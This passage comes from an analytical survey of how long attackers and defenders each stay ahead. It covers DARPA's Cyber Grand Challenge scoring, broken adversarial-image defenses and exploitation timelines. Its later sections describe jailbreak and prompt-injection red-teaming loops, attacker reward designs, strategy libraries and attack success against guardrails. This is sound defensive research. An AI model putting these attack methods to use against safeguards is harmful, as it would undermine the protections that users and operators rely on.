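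Uptime decided most of the 11 matches that had a winner, and only 3 were won by capturing a flag. Another 12 matches ended in draws. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to any flaw, such as those for remote login, and lost points when services went down.

All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a May 2025 model that newer ones have far surpassed, and people sometimes had to redirect them. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software used in the study, and the paper ends with a call for defenders to adopt it. That is a reason for caution about the recommendation, though the results under the stricter definitions don't make the software look good. Hack The Box closed the match platform in June 2025, so nobody can repeat the study there with newer models.

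### When patching costs points

DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge shows how a scoring rule can change what players do. DARPA (2016) hoped the contest would hasten the end of attackers' "inherent advantage". Seven automated systems competed for nearly $4 million in prizes at the final in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016, and no human could intervene. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, lists 96 rounds over about nine hours.

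The systems had to attack and defend a changing set of programs. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring, which they had helped to design. In each round, a team's score for one program was

100 × availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ranged from 0, for a program that was down, to 1, for a program that worked perfectly and ran at nearly full speed. Security was 2 if nobody broke into the team's copy that round and 1 if somebody did. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the share of the six opponents that the team successfully attacked.

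The qualifying event had used a similar formula, but the organisers tested each program against their own attacks, and a team that blocked none of them got a security score of 0. In the final, the organisers relied on the other teams to attack. Price and colleagues calculated what four strategies would earn on one program, leaving out the factor of 100. The right-hand column assumes a single opponent who does nothing.

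| Strategy | Qualifying event | Final |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack and defend perfectly | 4 | 4 |
| Only defend | 2 | 2 |
| Only attack | 0 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 |

Doing nothing earned no points in the qualifying event, but in the final it earned as much as a perfect defense unless an opponent attacked.

Patching a program also reduced its availability to 0 for a round and let the other teams download the new version and look for flaws. The organisers wanted to imitate the disruption caused by taking a real service offline.

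A working program earned 200 points in a round if nobody broke in and 100 if somebody did. Patching it in advance meant losing 200 points for one round, but saved 100 points in every later round when an attack would have worked. Leaving aside the points for attacking, a perfect patch therefore produced a net gain only if it prevented more than two rounds of break-ins.

Teams broke into only 20 of the 82 programs during the final. Price and colleagues conclude that teams would have scored higher by patching a program only after an attack on it had succeeded. This is harder than it sounds, because a system first has to detect the break-in.

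Team Shellphish, which placed third, patched nearly every program because it expected attackers to break about 70% of them (*Cyber Grand Shellphish*, 2017). Its system successfully attacked more programs than any other system and lost flags on fewer, but it lost about 17,000 points to downtime after patches. The team then recalculated its score under other strategies, leaving the opponents' moves unchanged.

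| Strategy | Points | Place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack, and patch nearly every program (the actual strategy) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Attack, but never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Attack, and patch a program only after attacking it | 271,506 | 1st |
| Do nothing | 255,678 | 3rd |

A separate analysis by the blogger fuzyll, *the only winning move* (2016), put the do-nothing score at 258,500, which would also have taken third place and its $750,000 prize. Both do-nothing scores could be somewhat too high, since some attacks may have failed only because every team had patched the flaw, and those would have worked against an idle system. Inactivity also seems to have done little harm to the actual winner, Mayhem, which stopped working properly around halfway through and still won with 270,042 points.

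Early patching could still help despite the downtime rule. The totals in fuzyll's table imply that break-ins affected 259 program-rounds, or about 3.2 rounds per program. That is above the break-even point of two, so perfect patches on every program, in place before the first attack, would have gained a little. But real patches were far from perfect. Team Shellphish had to withdraw 17 of its 78 patches, 10 because the program no longer worked and 7 because it ran too slowly.

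Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanical Phish*, report that DARPA kept part of the formula for performance penalties secret so that teams couldn't tailor their systems to it. One of the teams that crashed the most programs in the qualifying event missed the final because its patches performed poorly. Teams still found ways to exploit the scoring. They could strip out unnecessary data and processing that the organisers had added to the small programs, making room for general protections instead of the targeted repairs the organisers had hoped for.

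fuzyll still thinks the game was well designed. In that view, doing nothing scored well because the systems were immature and finding flaws was hard. This is partly right. If the attackers had broken 60 programs instead of 20, the same rules would have rewarded early patching. The outcome depended on the scoring and on the players' abilities together. In DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, where the scoring favoured repair, teams had much better reason to patch whatever they could.

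### What survives a change of rules

Even the rescored results don't show that the rules explain everything, which would mean that a contest could teach nothing about attack and defense in general. Players choose their strategies to suit the rules, so a different scoring system would have produced different entries. Nobody in the 2017 contest had a reason to give up average accuracy for a better worst-case score. With such a reason, many entrants might have rivaled the 24th-placed defense. Similarly, if every team in the Cyber Grand Challenge had waited to patch, attackers would have faced more unpatched programs and might have broken into more of them.

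Some rule changes also affect attacks in a predictable direction. Giving attackers more access can't weaken the best possible attack, because they can always ignore the extra access and use the old attack. A defense that holds against everything an attacker with full access can do will therefore also hold against an attacker who can only make queries. But a defense's success against limited attackers doesn't show that it will hold against stronger ones. The 2017 winner succeeded against limited attackers and failed badly against stronger ones.

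In practice, attackers may miss the best attack or use extra access badly. Brendel and colleagues point out that simple obstacles can defeat attacks that rely on a model's internals without making the model any harder to fool. A failed attack with full access is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than the logical argument suggests.

Skill also carried over between attack and defense. The Tsinghua team won all three tracks in 2017. In 2018, the team that won the defense and targeted attack tracks came third in the untargeted attack track, and the winner of that track came third in the other two. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, the system that broke into the most programs also lost flags on the fewest. This is probably partly because strong teams have more talent and computing power. But defenders also train and test their systems with attacks, so a better attack can help them build a better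 defense.

Repairing software without breaking it has been hard under quite different rules too. In 2016, one team had to withdraw more than a fifth of its patches because they broke or slowed the programs. In 2025, AI agents patched something in 25 entries but kept all services fully available in only 11. These figures aren't directly comparable, and patches didn't cause all of the 2025 downtime. Still, both suggest that counting patches alone makes defenders look better than they are.

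No single number describes the balance between attack and defense, because it depends on what counts as success. Patching beat break-ins by 26 percentage points in the 2025 matches, but the gap disappeared when a patch also had to keep the service running. The second definition is more relevant to a hospital or a bank, which can't count a patch as a success if it shuts down essential systems.

Real defenders also have some control over the rules. The operator of an image classifier can limit how many queries a customer sends, or watch for long runs of nearly identical pictures, which the 2018 contest did not allow. But it can't stop an attacker from building a similar classifier and practising on that.

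## How long a lead lasts before the other side answers

In all four views, attackers break defenses and defenders repair them, but none of the views specifies how long each side stays ahead. Users can be safe most of the time even if attackers eventually break every defense, as long as each break takes months to find and a day to fix.

### A simple model of exposure

Suppose attackers need a days on average to get past each new defense, and defenders then need d days to repair it. The system is safe for a days, exposed for d days, safe for another a days, and so on. Over a long period it is exposed for

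d / (a + d)

of the time.

When a company runs a chatbot on its own servers, a repair reaches every user at once. If attackers need 30 days after each repair to find a new attack, and the company needs 2 days to fix it, the chatbot is exposed 2/32 of the time, or about 6%. Repairs take longer to reach users when customers have to update a program themselves. If attackers again need 30 days but customers take 45 to install a repair, the program is exposed 45/75 of the time, or 60%.

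Exposure depends only on the ratio of the two times. If both sides became twice as fast, the chatbot would still be exposed 6% of the time, though attackers would break in twice as often. Faster repairs alone reduce exposure most, proportionally, where repairs are already quick. Halving the repair time d nearly halves the chatbot's exposure, to 3%, but lowers the program's only from 60% to 43%.

The model assumes that the two sides take turns, that a system has at most one open hole, that each repair closes the hole completely, and that an attack threatens everyone as soon as somebody finds it. Real systems often have several holes at once. If a company had ten systems like the chatbot, each exposed 6% of the time independently of the others, at least one would be exposed 48% of the time.

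Defenders also can't start a repair until they notice the attack, so d has to include that delay, which can be very long. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites an earlier study by Bilge and Dumitraş of 18 software flaws that attackers used before anyone disclosed them. The attacks lasted 312 days on average. Bilge and Dumitraş also found that the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times once the flaws became public, so days of exposure aren't equally harmful.

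### Breaking published defenses

The best-documented breaks are of defenses for image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine were supposed to resist attackers with full access to the model.

Seven of the nine defenses interfered with the gradient that attackers use to choose which pixels to change. Some used steps that have no usable gradient, and others used random changes to the image or very long chains of computation. Athalye and colleagues showed that an attacker could replace the steps that lacked a usable gradient with smooth approximations and average over the randomness. They broke six of the seven completely, leaving accuracy between 0% and 9%, and partly broke the seventh. The strongest of the nine defenses trained the classifier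 on attacked images and kept 47% accuracy. The winners of the 2018 image contest later used the same general approach.

How long the broken defenses lasted depends on which dates one compares. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the conference where the attacks appeared took place three months after ICLR, but the attack paper was already public in February 2018, before ICLR met.

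Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke 13 more defenses. Five dated from 2020, seven from 2019 and one from 2018. Since the paper came out in February 2020, the newest had lasted less than two months and the oldest between 13 and 26 months.

These intervals are upper limits on the time attackers needed. Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known tools, so a skilled attacker could probably have broken each defense on the day it appeared. The delay mostly reflects when someone first tried. Defenses kept failing even as their inventors tested them better. By 2020, inventors tested nearly all new defenses with adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017, but many reused an attack designed for an earlier defense without adapting it to their own.

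Language models have seen even shorter leads. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, report that attackers publicly broke representation rerouting, one of the best defenses of its time, within hours of its release. (It is the method behind Circuit Breakers, which Nasr and colleagues broke again in 2025.)

### Repairing safeguards after a few jailbreaks

Peng and colleagues conclude that developers should expect jailbreaks and get better at repairing the damage. In the model's terms, they want to shorten d rather than lengthen a.

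Researchers tested how much a defender can learn from very few examples. They attacked three language models, each behind a filter that screens incoming messages, with six kinds of jailbreak. The defender saw one successful example of each kind. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of each, covering a range of forbidden requests, and the researchers retrained the filter on these and ordinary messages.

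The retrained filter cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions, such as a request hidden in a different code, the factor was more than 15. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly. Text-matching rules written by a language model worked nearly as well against the original kinds but much worse against the altered ones.

The altered versions were a static attack set, though, so the test can't show how long the repair would have held. It also measured how many examples the repair needed, not how many hours it took. The test assumed that the developer would find out about each successful jailbreak afterwards, which is too late if a single answer can do serious harm.

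Repairs to working systems have taken weeks. The Microsoft-led email contest's organisers needed nearly six weeks to rebuild their defenses. Claude Fable 5 returned worldwide 22 days after its release, although that also includes the time the US government took to restrict the model and then allow it back.

If attackers needed seven hours to break a model after each repair, about as long as the UK AI Security Institute's experts needed for one model in 2025, and each repair took three weeks, the model would be exposed 99% of the time. Lowering that to 50% would require repairs to take seven hours too. This is pessimistic, because few attackers are as skilled as those experts or start work the moment a repair goes live. But the outlook is worse for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't repair copies that other people already hold. Once attackers break the model,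 those copies stay exposed.

### Contests held repeatedly

ASVspoof, a series of contests in detecting fake speech, began in 2015 and reached its fifth edition in 2024. The organisers supply genuine and fake recordings, and teams submit detectors. The usual score is the equal error rate, a detector's error rate at the setting where it rejects genuine speech as often as it accepts fakes.

Error rates from the first three editions don't form a trend. *Detection of Doctored Speech* (2022) explains that the 2015 edition covered only synthetic and converted voices, the 2017 edition covered only replayed recordings, and the 2019 edition was the first to cover all three. The 2017 recordings also had flaws serious enough to require a corrected version.

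The 2019 and 2021 editions are easier to compare. The telephone task described in *ASVspoof 2021* (Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reused 13 attack methods and 48 speakers from 2019 and sent the recordings over real phone systems. Yamagishi and colleagues consider the results close to those of earlier editions. A new deepfake task that year used more than 100 attack methods.

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers asked volunteers to build the 2024 attacks and tune them against practice detectors. The RawNet2 detector design was a baseline in both years, so its results give a rough idea of how much harder the tests became.

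| Test | Fake speech | Error of RawNet2 | Error of best entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021, telephone | 13 methods from 2019 | 9.5% | 1.3% |
| 2021, deepfake | More than 100 methods | 22.4% | 15.6% |
| 2024, detection | New methods, some tuned against detectors | 36.0% | 8.6%, or 2.6% with outside data |

The two 2021 tests make the fairest comparison, because the organisers trained RawNet2 on the same 2019 recordings for both. Its error more than doubled on the test with the wider range of attacks. Some of the increase may come from that test's recordings, which also included new sources and different kinds of compression. The 2024 test changed even more, with over 4,000 speakers in the source recordings instead of about 100, and recordings made on everyday devices instead of in a studio.

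Practice scores on ASVspoof's deepfake task poorly predicted how well detectors would handle new attacks. Over six weeks, teams cut the error from 11.6% to 0.10%. The final test then added attacks and conditions that the practice set lacked, and the best entry's error was 15.6%. In 2024, by contrast, the best entries regained most of the performance that the baselines had lost. But the attackers couldn't respond to the new detectors, so ASVspoof's results are biased toward the defense, the opposite of contests with frozen defenses.

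A series of malware contests started without any defenders. Under the 2019 rules, set out in Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, contestants had full access to three open-source detectors and had to alter 50 malicious programs so that they evaded the detectors but still worked.

In 2020 the organisers added a defender track, which drew only two valid entries in more than five weeks, according to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020). The new track meant that two of the three detectors were secret, so attackers could query them but not inspect them. A rule that broke ties in favour of the team with fewer queries also made attackers more cautious. Of about 60 people who registered, five got a working program past at least one detector.

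Despite those obstacles, one team got every program past all three detectors on September 6, 31 days after the attacks began. It had disguised the malicious content and added features common in harmless software. The same team had also built one of the two secret detectors, so it knew part of the target unusually well.

A later edition of the contest had six detectors to attack. Staff from Kaspersky, a security company, first trained their own detector and calculated changes to the files that would fool it, but five of the six contest detectors still caught the altered files. The winning entry used simpler changes.

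The winning defense also flagged most of the harmless programs that Kaspersky's staff tried on it. The organisers had required detectors to pass a test on clean files, but Kaspersky's staff thought the test set was too narrow. Part of the winner's resistance to attack therefore probably came from flagging nearly everything unfamiliar.

### Exploiting and patching ordinary software

Flaws in ordinary software provide far more data, but the figures measure the time between different pairs of events. Attackers may exploit a flaw before or after its disclosure, and once the developer releases a patch, organisations install it at different times or not at all.

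The security company Mandiant measures attackers' time from the release of the patch. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives its latest figure, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds earlier ones. VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, counts from a flaw's publication in the public register (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). Two other security companies published figures this autumn. Rapid7's cover 43 serious flaws (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). CrowdStrike's count from the publication of working attack code (Lagonsin, 2026, *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*).

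Bonhomme and Dulaunoy measured when patches became available to defenders. Two other reports, by Verizon and the rating agency Moody's, look at when organisations installed them. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) covers the Verizon report, and Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026) summarises the Moody's report.

| Reply | Period | Interval | Source |
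| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers break image defenses | 2018 | 3 months or less | Athalye and colleagues |
| Attackers break image defenses | 2018 to 2020 | Under 2 months to 26 months | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Attackers break a language-model defense | 2024 | Hours | Peng and colleagues |
| Attackers evade all three malware detectors | 2020 | 31 days | CUJO AI |
| Attackers exploit a flaw after its patch (mean, Mandiant) | 2018, 2024, 2025 | 63, −1 and −7 days | Help Net Security |
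| Attackers exploit a flaw after its publication (median, VulnCheck) | 2025, first half of 2026 | 120 and 80 days | Garrity |
| Attackers exploit a serious flaw after its disclosure (average, Rapid7) | Third quarter of 2026 | 3 days | Pogorelec |
| Attackers use published attack code (CrowdStrike) | Reported November 2026 | Within 48 hours for 91% of flaws | Lagonsin |
| Suppliers release a patch after exploitation (median, if the patch came second) | Data to November 2026 | 7.6 days | Bonhomme and Dulaunoy |
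| Organisations install a patch (median, Verizon) | 2025 and 2026 reports | 32 and 43 days | Help Net Security |
| Organisations patch an exploited flaw (median, Moody's) | February 2026 data | 87 days | Poireault |
| Developers retrain a jailbreak filter | 2024 | One example per kind of jailbreak, no time given | Peng and colleagues |

The 2026 figures for attackers range from hours to months largely because they cover different flaws. Rapid7 looked at newly disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within one quarter, which excludes any that attackers will first exploit next year. VulnCheck's median includes old flaws that attackers had only just begun to exploit. CrowdStrike's 91% probably refers to flaws that it saw attackers use, since the number of flaws added to VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 was only about 1.4% of the number added to the public register.

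This choice can decide which side seems to win. An organisation that installs a patch 43 days after disclosure is exposed for 40 days if attacks start on day 3, but not at all if they start on day 80.

Attackers seem to be getting faster, though by less than the most striking figures suggest. Mandiant's mean time from patch to attack fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025. But the mean includes attacks that came before the patch, which count as negative values and weren't replies to it. The mean could have fallen because attackers used more flaws that nobody else knew about, even if they took just as long as before to exploit a patched one.

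VulnCheck's median fell by a third, but the number of flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication stayed at about 200. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports that the share they exploited on or before the day of publication rose from 23.6% in 2024 to 29% in 2025. That share fell back to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. Publications of new flaws grew by 45% in half a year, which may explain some of the drop in the median, because recent flaws made up more of what attackers could choose from.

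Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives another sign of acceleration. The median time before the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed a flaw as exploited fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. These figures also depend on how quickly the agency updates its list.

Defenders appear to be getting slower at installing patches. Verizon's median time to patch rose by 11 days in a year, to 43 days, and the share of flaws on CISA's list that organisations had fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%. Verizon's median presumably leaves out the many flaws that organisations haven't finished fixing. Moody's figure seems to include them, which may be why it is twice as long.

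Writing a patch often takes less time than installing it. AI systems in DARPA's 2025 contest took 45 minutes on average to write one, so an organisation that takes weeks to install patches would gain little even if they were written instantly. CISA now recommends patching the riskiest flaws within as little as three days.

The dates behind all these figures are poor. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy collected 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and found a patch date for only 15.7% of them. None had a record of when the developer first learned of the flaw. Most of the exploitation dates were the dates when a catalogue listed the flaw, sometimes years after the first attack. In the first version of their measurements, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually the dates when someone published attack code.

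After the least reliable dates were excluded, there were 366 flaws for which it was clear whether the recorded exploitation or the recorded patch came first. The patch came second for only 59 of these, so the 7.6-day median is based on a small and unusual group.

The exposure model requires the time from one repair to the next successful attack on the same system, and none of these sources measures that. Even perfect dates for single flaws would show only how soon attackers exploit a flaw they have just learned about.

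## Whether defenses trained round by round hold against new attackers

In a laboratory, researchers can see what happens after each repair by making both sides programs and running ten rounds of attack and repair in a day. They improve an attacker against the current defender, train the defender on the attacks that got through, and repeat. They can also freeze one side while the other keeps learning, which separates the two sides' contributions more cleanly than a contest between people can. (League training, as in AlphaStar, does this with a whole population instead of one pair.)

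The defender in these experiments faces only one attacker. Attack success often falls, sometimes almost to zero, which suggests that defense gains on that attacker with each round. The four views differ on what happens when the defender faces a different one.

### One cycle, step by step

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained both the attacker and the defender in *CHASE*, so their method shows the cycle most clearly. The attacker is a language model with 14 billion parameters, and the defender is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta.

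The cycle starts with a harmful request that the defender would normally refuse. The attacker writes eight new versions of it. Its instructions say to keep the meaning of the request but give no examples of jailbreaks, so it has to discover for itself what works. The defender answers each version, and other models judge the answers. The attacker's reward is

bypass × intent, where bypass = (1 − r) × (s + c) / 2.

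Here r is 1 if the defender refused and 0 if it didn't. On scales from 0 to 1, s measures how specific the answer is, c measures how convincing it is, and intent measures how far it satisfies the original request.

Suppose an answer scores 0.8 for specificity and 0.6 for convincingness, which gives a bypass score of 0.7. If it also scores 0.9 for intent, the attacker's reward is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If the attacker got the same bypass score by turning the request into something harmless, intent might be 0.1 and the reward only 0.07. Averaging bypass and intent instead of multiplying them would give 0.4, so the attacker could get a fairly high reward by asking harmless questions. Training then makes the attacker more likely to write versions like those that scored above the average of their group of eight.

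Next the defender trains on about 800 disguised requests that got through, along with about 800 of the original requests. It scores 0 for complying and between 0.55 and 1 for refusing, with higher scores for refusals that give reasons and point to safe information. This training raises the share of disguised requests it refuses from zero to 48%. The gain is only partial because the defender at first complies with disguised requests in nearly every attempt. Those attempts all score zero, so there is little difference in score for it to learn from.

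To make the refusals reliable, Markasserithodi and colleagues sampled many answers from the half-trained defender, kept its best refusals and trained it to imitate them. They mixed in ordinary questions paired with helpful answers so the defender wouldn't learn to refuse everything. The attacker then started the next cycle against the hardened defender.

Over three cycles, the attacker's raw success rate rose from 51% to 62% and then 76%, but the average convincingness of the answers it obtained fell from 4.79 out of 5 to 2.83 and then 2.38. A combined score, in which refusals score zero and more specific and convincing answers score higher, fell from 0.47 to 0.24 and then 0.22.

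The attacker's success rate therefore rose, but it did worse on the second measure, which is closer to actual harm because a vague answer to a dangerous question is of little use. Almost all of the defender's improvement on that measure came in the second cycle. The success rate may have risen because the defender had started giving weak answers where it used to refuse or comply fully, and a yes-or-no test for refusal counts every weak answer as a successful attack.

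### Freezing one side

Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative controls in *CODEL*. Their defender, CoDeL, is an AI agent that must resist indirect prompt injections while finishing its user's task. They trained it on AgentDojo, a widely used set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with attacks planted in the material the agent reads.

CoDeL's attacker is a search program that uses a fixed language model to write attacks. For each task, it keeps a tree of choices: when to plant the text, which kind of trick to use, and how to word it. It records each result against every choice that led to it, then returns to choices that have worked while still trying those it has explored less. It favours attacks that take effect only after the agent has worked normally for several steps, because a defender can easily spot an instruction that disrupts the task immediately.

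The defender's reward scores safety and usefulness separately. At each step, the defender gains 2 points for recognising and refusing an attack and loses 8 if the attack succeeds. It gains 1.2 for advancing the user's task and loses 2.5 for wasting the step. Refusing an attack but wasting the step therefore totals −0.5, while refusing it and advancing the task totals 3.2. The defender also loses a small amount for badly formatted output. A quarter of the training prompts contain no attack.

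| Run | Attack success at the start | Attack success later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides learn | 29.4% | 3.2% after ten rounds |
| Attacker frozen | 40.4% | 4.5% within three rounds, then down to zero |
| Defender frozen | 27.3% | 66.2% |

The frozen-defender run matters most for interpreting the fall to 3.2% in the first row. The same kind of search more than doubled its success when the defender was frozen, so the fall must have come from the defender learning faster than the attacker, not just from the attacker running out of new attacks.

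With the attacker frozen, the defender trained against AgentDojo's original static attack set and soon stopped every attack in it. But on a separate test with tasks it hadn't trained on, attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time, compared with 4.2% against the defender from the full loop.

The contest was also unequal because the defender's weights changed every round, while the model writing the attacks stayed the same. The search tried 15 attacks per task in each round, whereas Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 queries per target. The search's roughly 2,000 calls to the attack model cost about $20 in total, and a complete run took 14 hours on eight high-end processors. Yang and colleagues also end training early if attack success stays very low for five rounds, so they could miss a late recovery by the attacker.

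### Where the gains level off

Results against attackers from the same round can't show whether a defender has forgotten older attacks. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports a full cross-play table, which pairs the defender from each round with the attacker from every round. The defender is a guardrail, a separate model that approves or blocks each action an AI agent proposes. It explains why it blocked an action, which helps an honest agent correct its mistake but also helps an attacker who reads the explanation work out what to try next.

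In FORK, both sides' models stay fixed. After each round, a language model reviews what happened and edits a written list of lessons for the attacker or the guardrail. The attacker gets five attempts at each harmful goal and sees every refusal. Each side gets four updates and practises against a mixture of the other's past versions, weighted towards those it did worst against.

Attacks succeeded about 97% of the time with no guardrail. When the guardrail had only its hand-written starting instructions and no learned lessons, the average success rate over all attackers was 51.0%. The first update cut this to 36.5% and the second to 32.7%. After that it stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%, and Man and colleagues chose the guardrail from the second update for use. The starting instructions therefore lowered the success rate by about 46 percentage points, while the learning that followed lowered it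 by at most another 18 or so.

Three later attacker updates raised success against the current guardrail by only 1.6, 4.7 and 1.6 percentage points. With 65 training scenarios, that is about one, three and one extra break-ins, which could be chance in a single run. The strongest attacker also varied by guardrail. The third of the four attackers did best against the first three guardrails, the second did best against the next one, and the fourth did best against the last. This fits the idea that neither side keeps its lead, although these shifts were small compared with the first two gains for defense.

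In *EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), gains also level off after about two rounds, but a round there is one attempt to handle a single request safely. A guard model rewrites a suspicious request into safer instructions for a chatbot, another model scores the chatbot's answer, and the guard tries again if the score is too low. On one small chatbot, one round cut the success rate of a standard jailbreak method from 41.9% to 8.1%. Two rounds brought it to 2.8%, five to 2.2% and ten to 3.4%. The guard wasn't being trained and the attacks were fixed, so this shows diminishing returns from retrying, not a balance between two sides that are both learning.

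Li and colleagues also ran an attack program that could adapt to the defense over up to 20 tries. It succeeded against the four small chatbots in 31% to 45% of cases without a defense and 6% to 11% with one. The guard had trained on attacks from the same program, so this was not a test against a new attacker.

### Attackers from outside the loop

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test so far. The attacker keeps a library of 200 jailbreak strategies. It collects some from public sources, combines and alters those it has to make others, and adds a strategy only after it has worked on a test model. It can apply up to three strategies to the same request, choosing the next one after seeing how the last attempt failed.

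Qi and colleagues used this attacker on the released defenders from Lifelong Safety Alignment (LSA) and MAGIC, two earlier projects that had each trained attackers and defenders against each other. Qi's attacker succeeded more than 92% of the time against every defender.

That result shows that alternating training had not made these models hard to break. Judging whether the training helped at all would require the same attacker's success rate against the models before training. DARWIN's attacker is also very strong. On a standard set of harmful requests, with at most 60 queries for each, it succeeded 93.7% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 78.2% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. MAGIC's own attacker succeeded 73.5% and 36.2% of the time against the same two models, so MAGIC's defender had trained against a considerably weaker opponent.

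Other defenders did better against attackers they hadn't trained with.

| Defender | New attacker | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSA and MAGIC | DARWIN's attacker | Over 92% success |
| DARWIN's own filter | Kinds of attack left out of its training | Success fell from 54% to 26% as training went on |
| CHASE | Five published jailbreak methods | Average combined score fell from 0.479 to 0.115 over three cycles |
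| CoDeL | Two sets of adaptive injections | 8.1% and 12.4% success |
| FORK, with the guardrail model used in training | A different attacker model on new tasks | 31.1% success, against 39.3% before training |

The test of DARWIN's filter has the best control. As the attacker's library grew from 50 strategies to 200, the success rate of unfamiliar attacks fell to 26%. In the control run, where the library stayed at 50, it ended at 49%. The attacker's new strategies therefore seem to have helped the filter generalize, although about a quarter of unfamiliar attacks still got through.

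CHASE's defender improved most against methods that search for prompts in different ways but often end up with similar fictional or persuasive framings. It did worst against PAIR, which uses each refusal to rewrite the request. After three cycles, PAIR's combined score had fallen from 0.63 to 0.22 on one set of requests and from 0.71 to 0.28 on another. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu worked slightly better on one set after training than before, though the score remained low.

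The new attackers succeeded against CoDeL about two and a half to four times as often as its training partner did in the last round. CoDeL still beat the best rival defense, MetaSecAlign, which let through 18.9% and 17.5% of attacks. But the search program that Nasr and colleagues tuned against MetaSecAlign had succeeded 96% of the time. Although Yang and colleagues tested a different version of MetaSecAlign, retrained on smaller models, the gap suggests that the new attackers in the CoDeL tests were far from the strongest available, and that a search tuned against CoDeL would break it more than 12% of the time.

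FORK started with a guardrail that gave explanations, and training cut attackers' success from 39.3% to 31.1%. But an untrained guardrail that gave the same short refusal every time held them to 30.3%, so the learned lessons didn't make the guardrail safer than a fixed refusal. They did make it more useful, since agents under attack completed 68.4% of their proper tasks instead of 58.6%.

### Attackers that repeat themselves

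One possible reason defenders fail against new attackers is that the attacker they train against settles on a few tricks, and they learn to stop only those. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) studied how this narrowing happens. In each iteration, an attacker model wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. A judge marked each attack as a success or a failure, and training made the attacker more likely to write attacks like the successful ones. In two of the three runs, the defender also had a training update after every second iteration.

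Tava converted each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured variety as the average distance between attacks on the same request. A score of 1 matches the untrained attacker's variety. The last column gives each attacker's success against the untrained defender, so the three can be compared.

| Run | Variety after 12 iterations | Variety after 24 | Successful attacks after 24 |
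| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides learn | 0.89 | 0.55 | 84% |
| Defender frozen | 0.50 | 0.52 | 67% |
| Both learn, attacker at half speed | 1.00 | 0.71 | 53% |

A learning defender delayed the loss of variety in the attacks but didn't prevent it. By the end of the first run, between 83% and 88% of the attacks began with the same four words. Tava traces this mainly to the reward, which was given only for success and so gave the attacker no incentive to try different attacks. From the first iteration, successful attacks were more alike than the batch as a whole, and a new attack that resembled an earlier success was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to work.

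Tava's study doesn't show that narrow attackers caused the failures against DARWIN, because it didn't involve LSA or MAGIC and didn't test its own defenders against new attackers. Each condition had only one run, and chance differences were large. The first two runs had identical settings until the first defender update, but their variety scores differed by 0.16 at that point. Attacks also got longer during training, which explains part of the decline in variety. After correcting for length, the final scores were 0.68, 0.57 and 0.84.

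The finding also applies more to some loops than to others. CoDeL's search gives a bonus to neglected choices, DARWIN discards strategies that resemble ones it already has, and FORK keeps its old attackers. The explanation is more plausible for MAGIC, which trains its attacker by reinforcement learning, as Tava did.

An experiment with CHASE supports the other half of the explanation, that narrow training produces a narrow defense. Markasserithodi and colleagues trained a second defender in the same way, but on attacks from PAIR alone instead of their own attacker's. This defender cut PAIR's combined score by 87% on one set of requests and 72% on the other. It cut the score of TAP, a different attack method, by only 9% and 13%, compared with 46% and 54% for the defender trained on CHASE's own attacks. Together the two studies make a reasonable case, but someone still needs to measure an attacker's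 variety and its defender's later failures in the same loop.

### What a falling curve is worth

Attack success doesn't always fall during round-by-round training. In Tava's first run, attacks on the learning defender succeeded 16% to 34% of the time in iterations 7 to 12 and 57% to 65% in the last four. In *Peer Pressure*, where models hid and caught flaws in code, the rate stayed near 14% throughout. Part of the difference comes from how much training each side gets. Tava's defender took about a dozen small training steps per update, while CoDeL's trained much more heavily against an attacker whose model couldn't learn. Researchers choose these amounts, so how fast attack success rises or falls can reflect their settings as much as any advantage of attack or defense.

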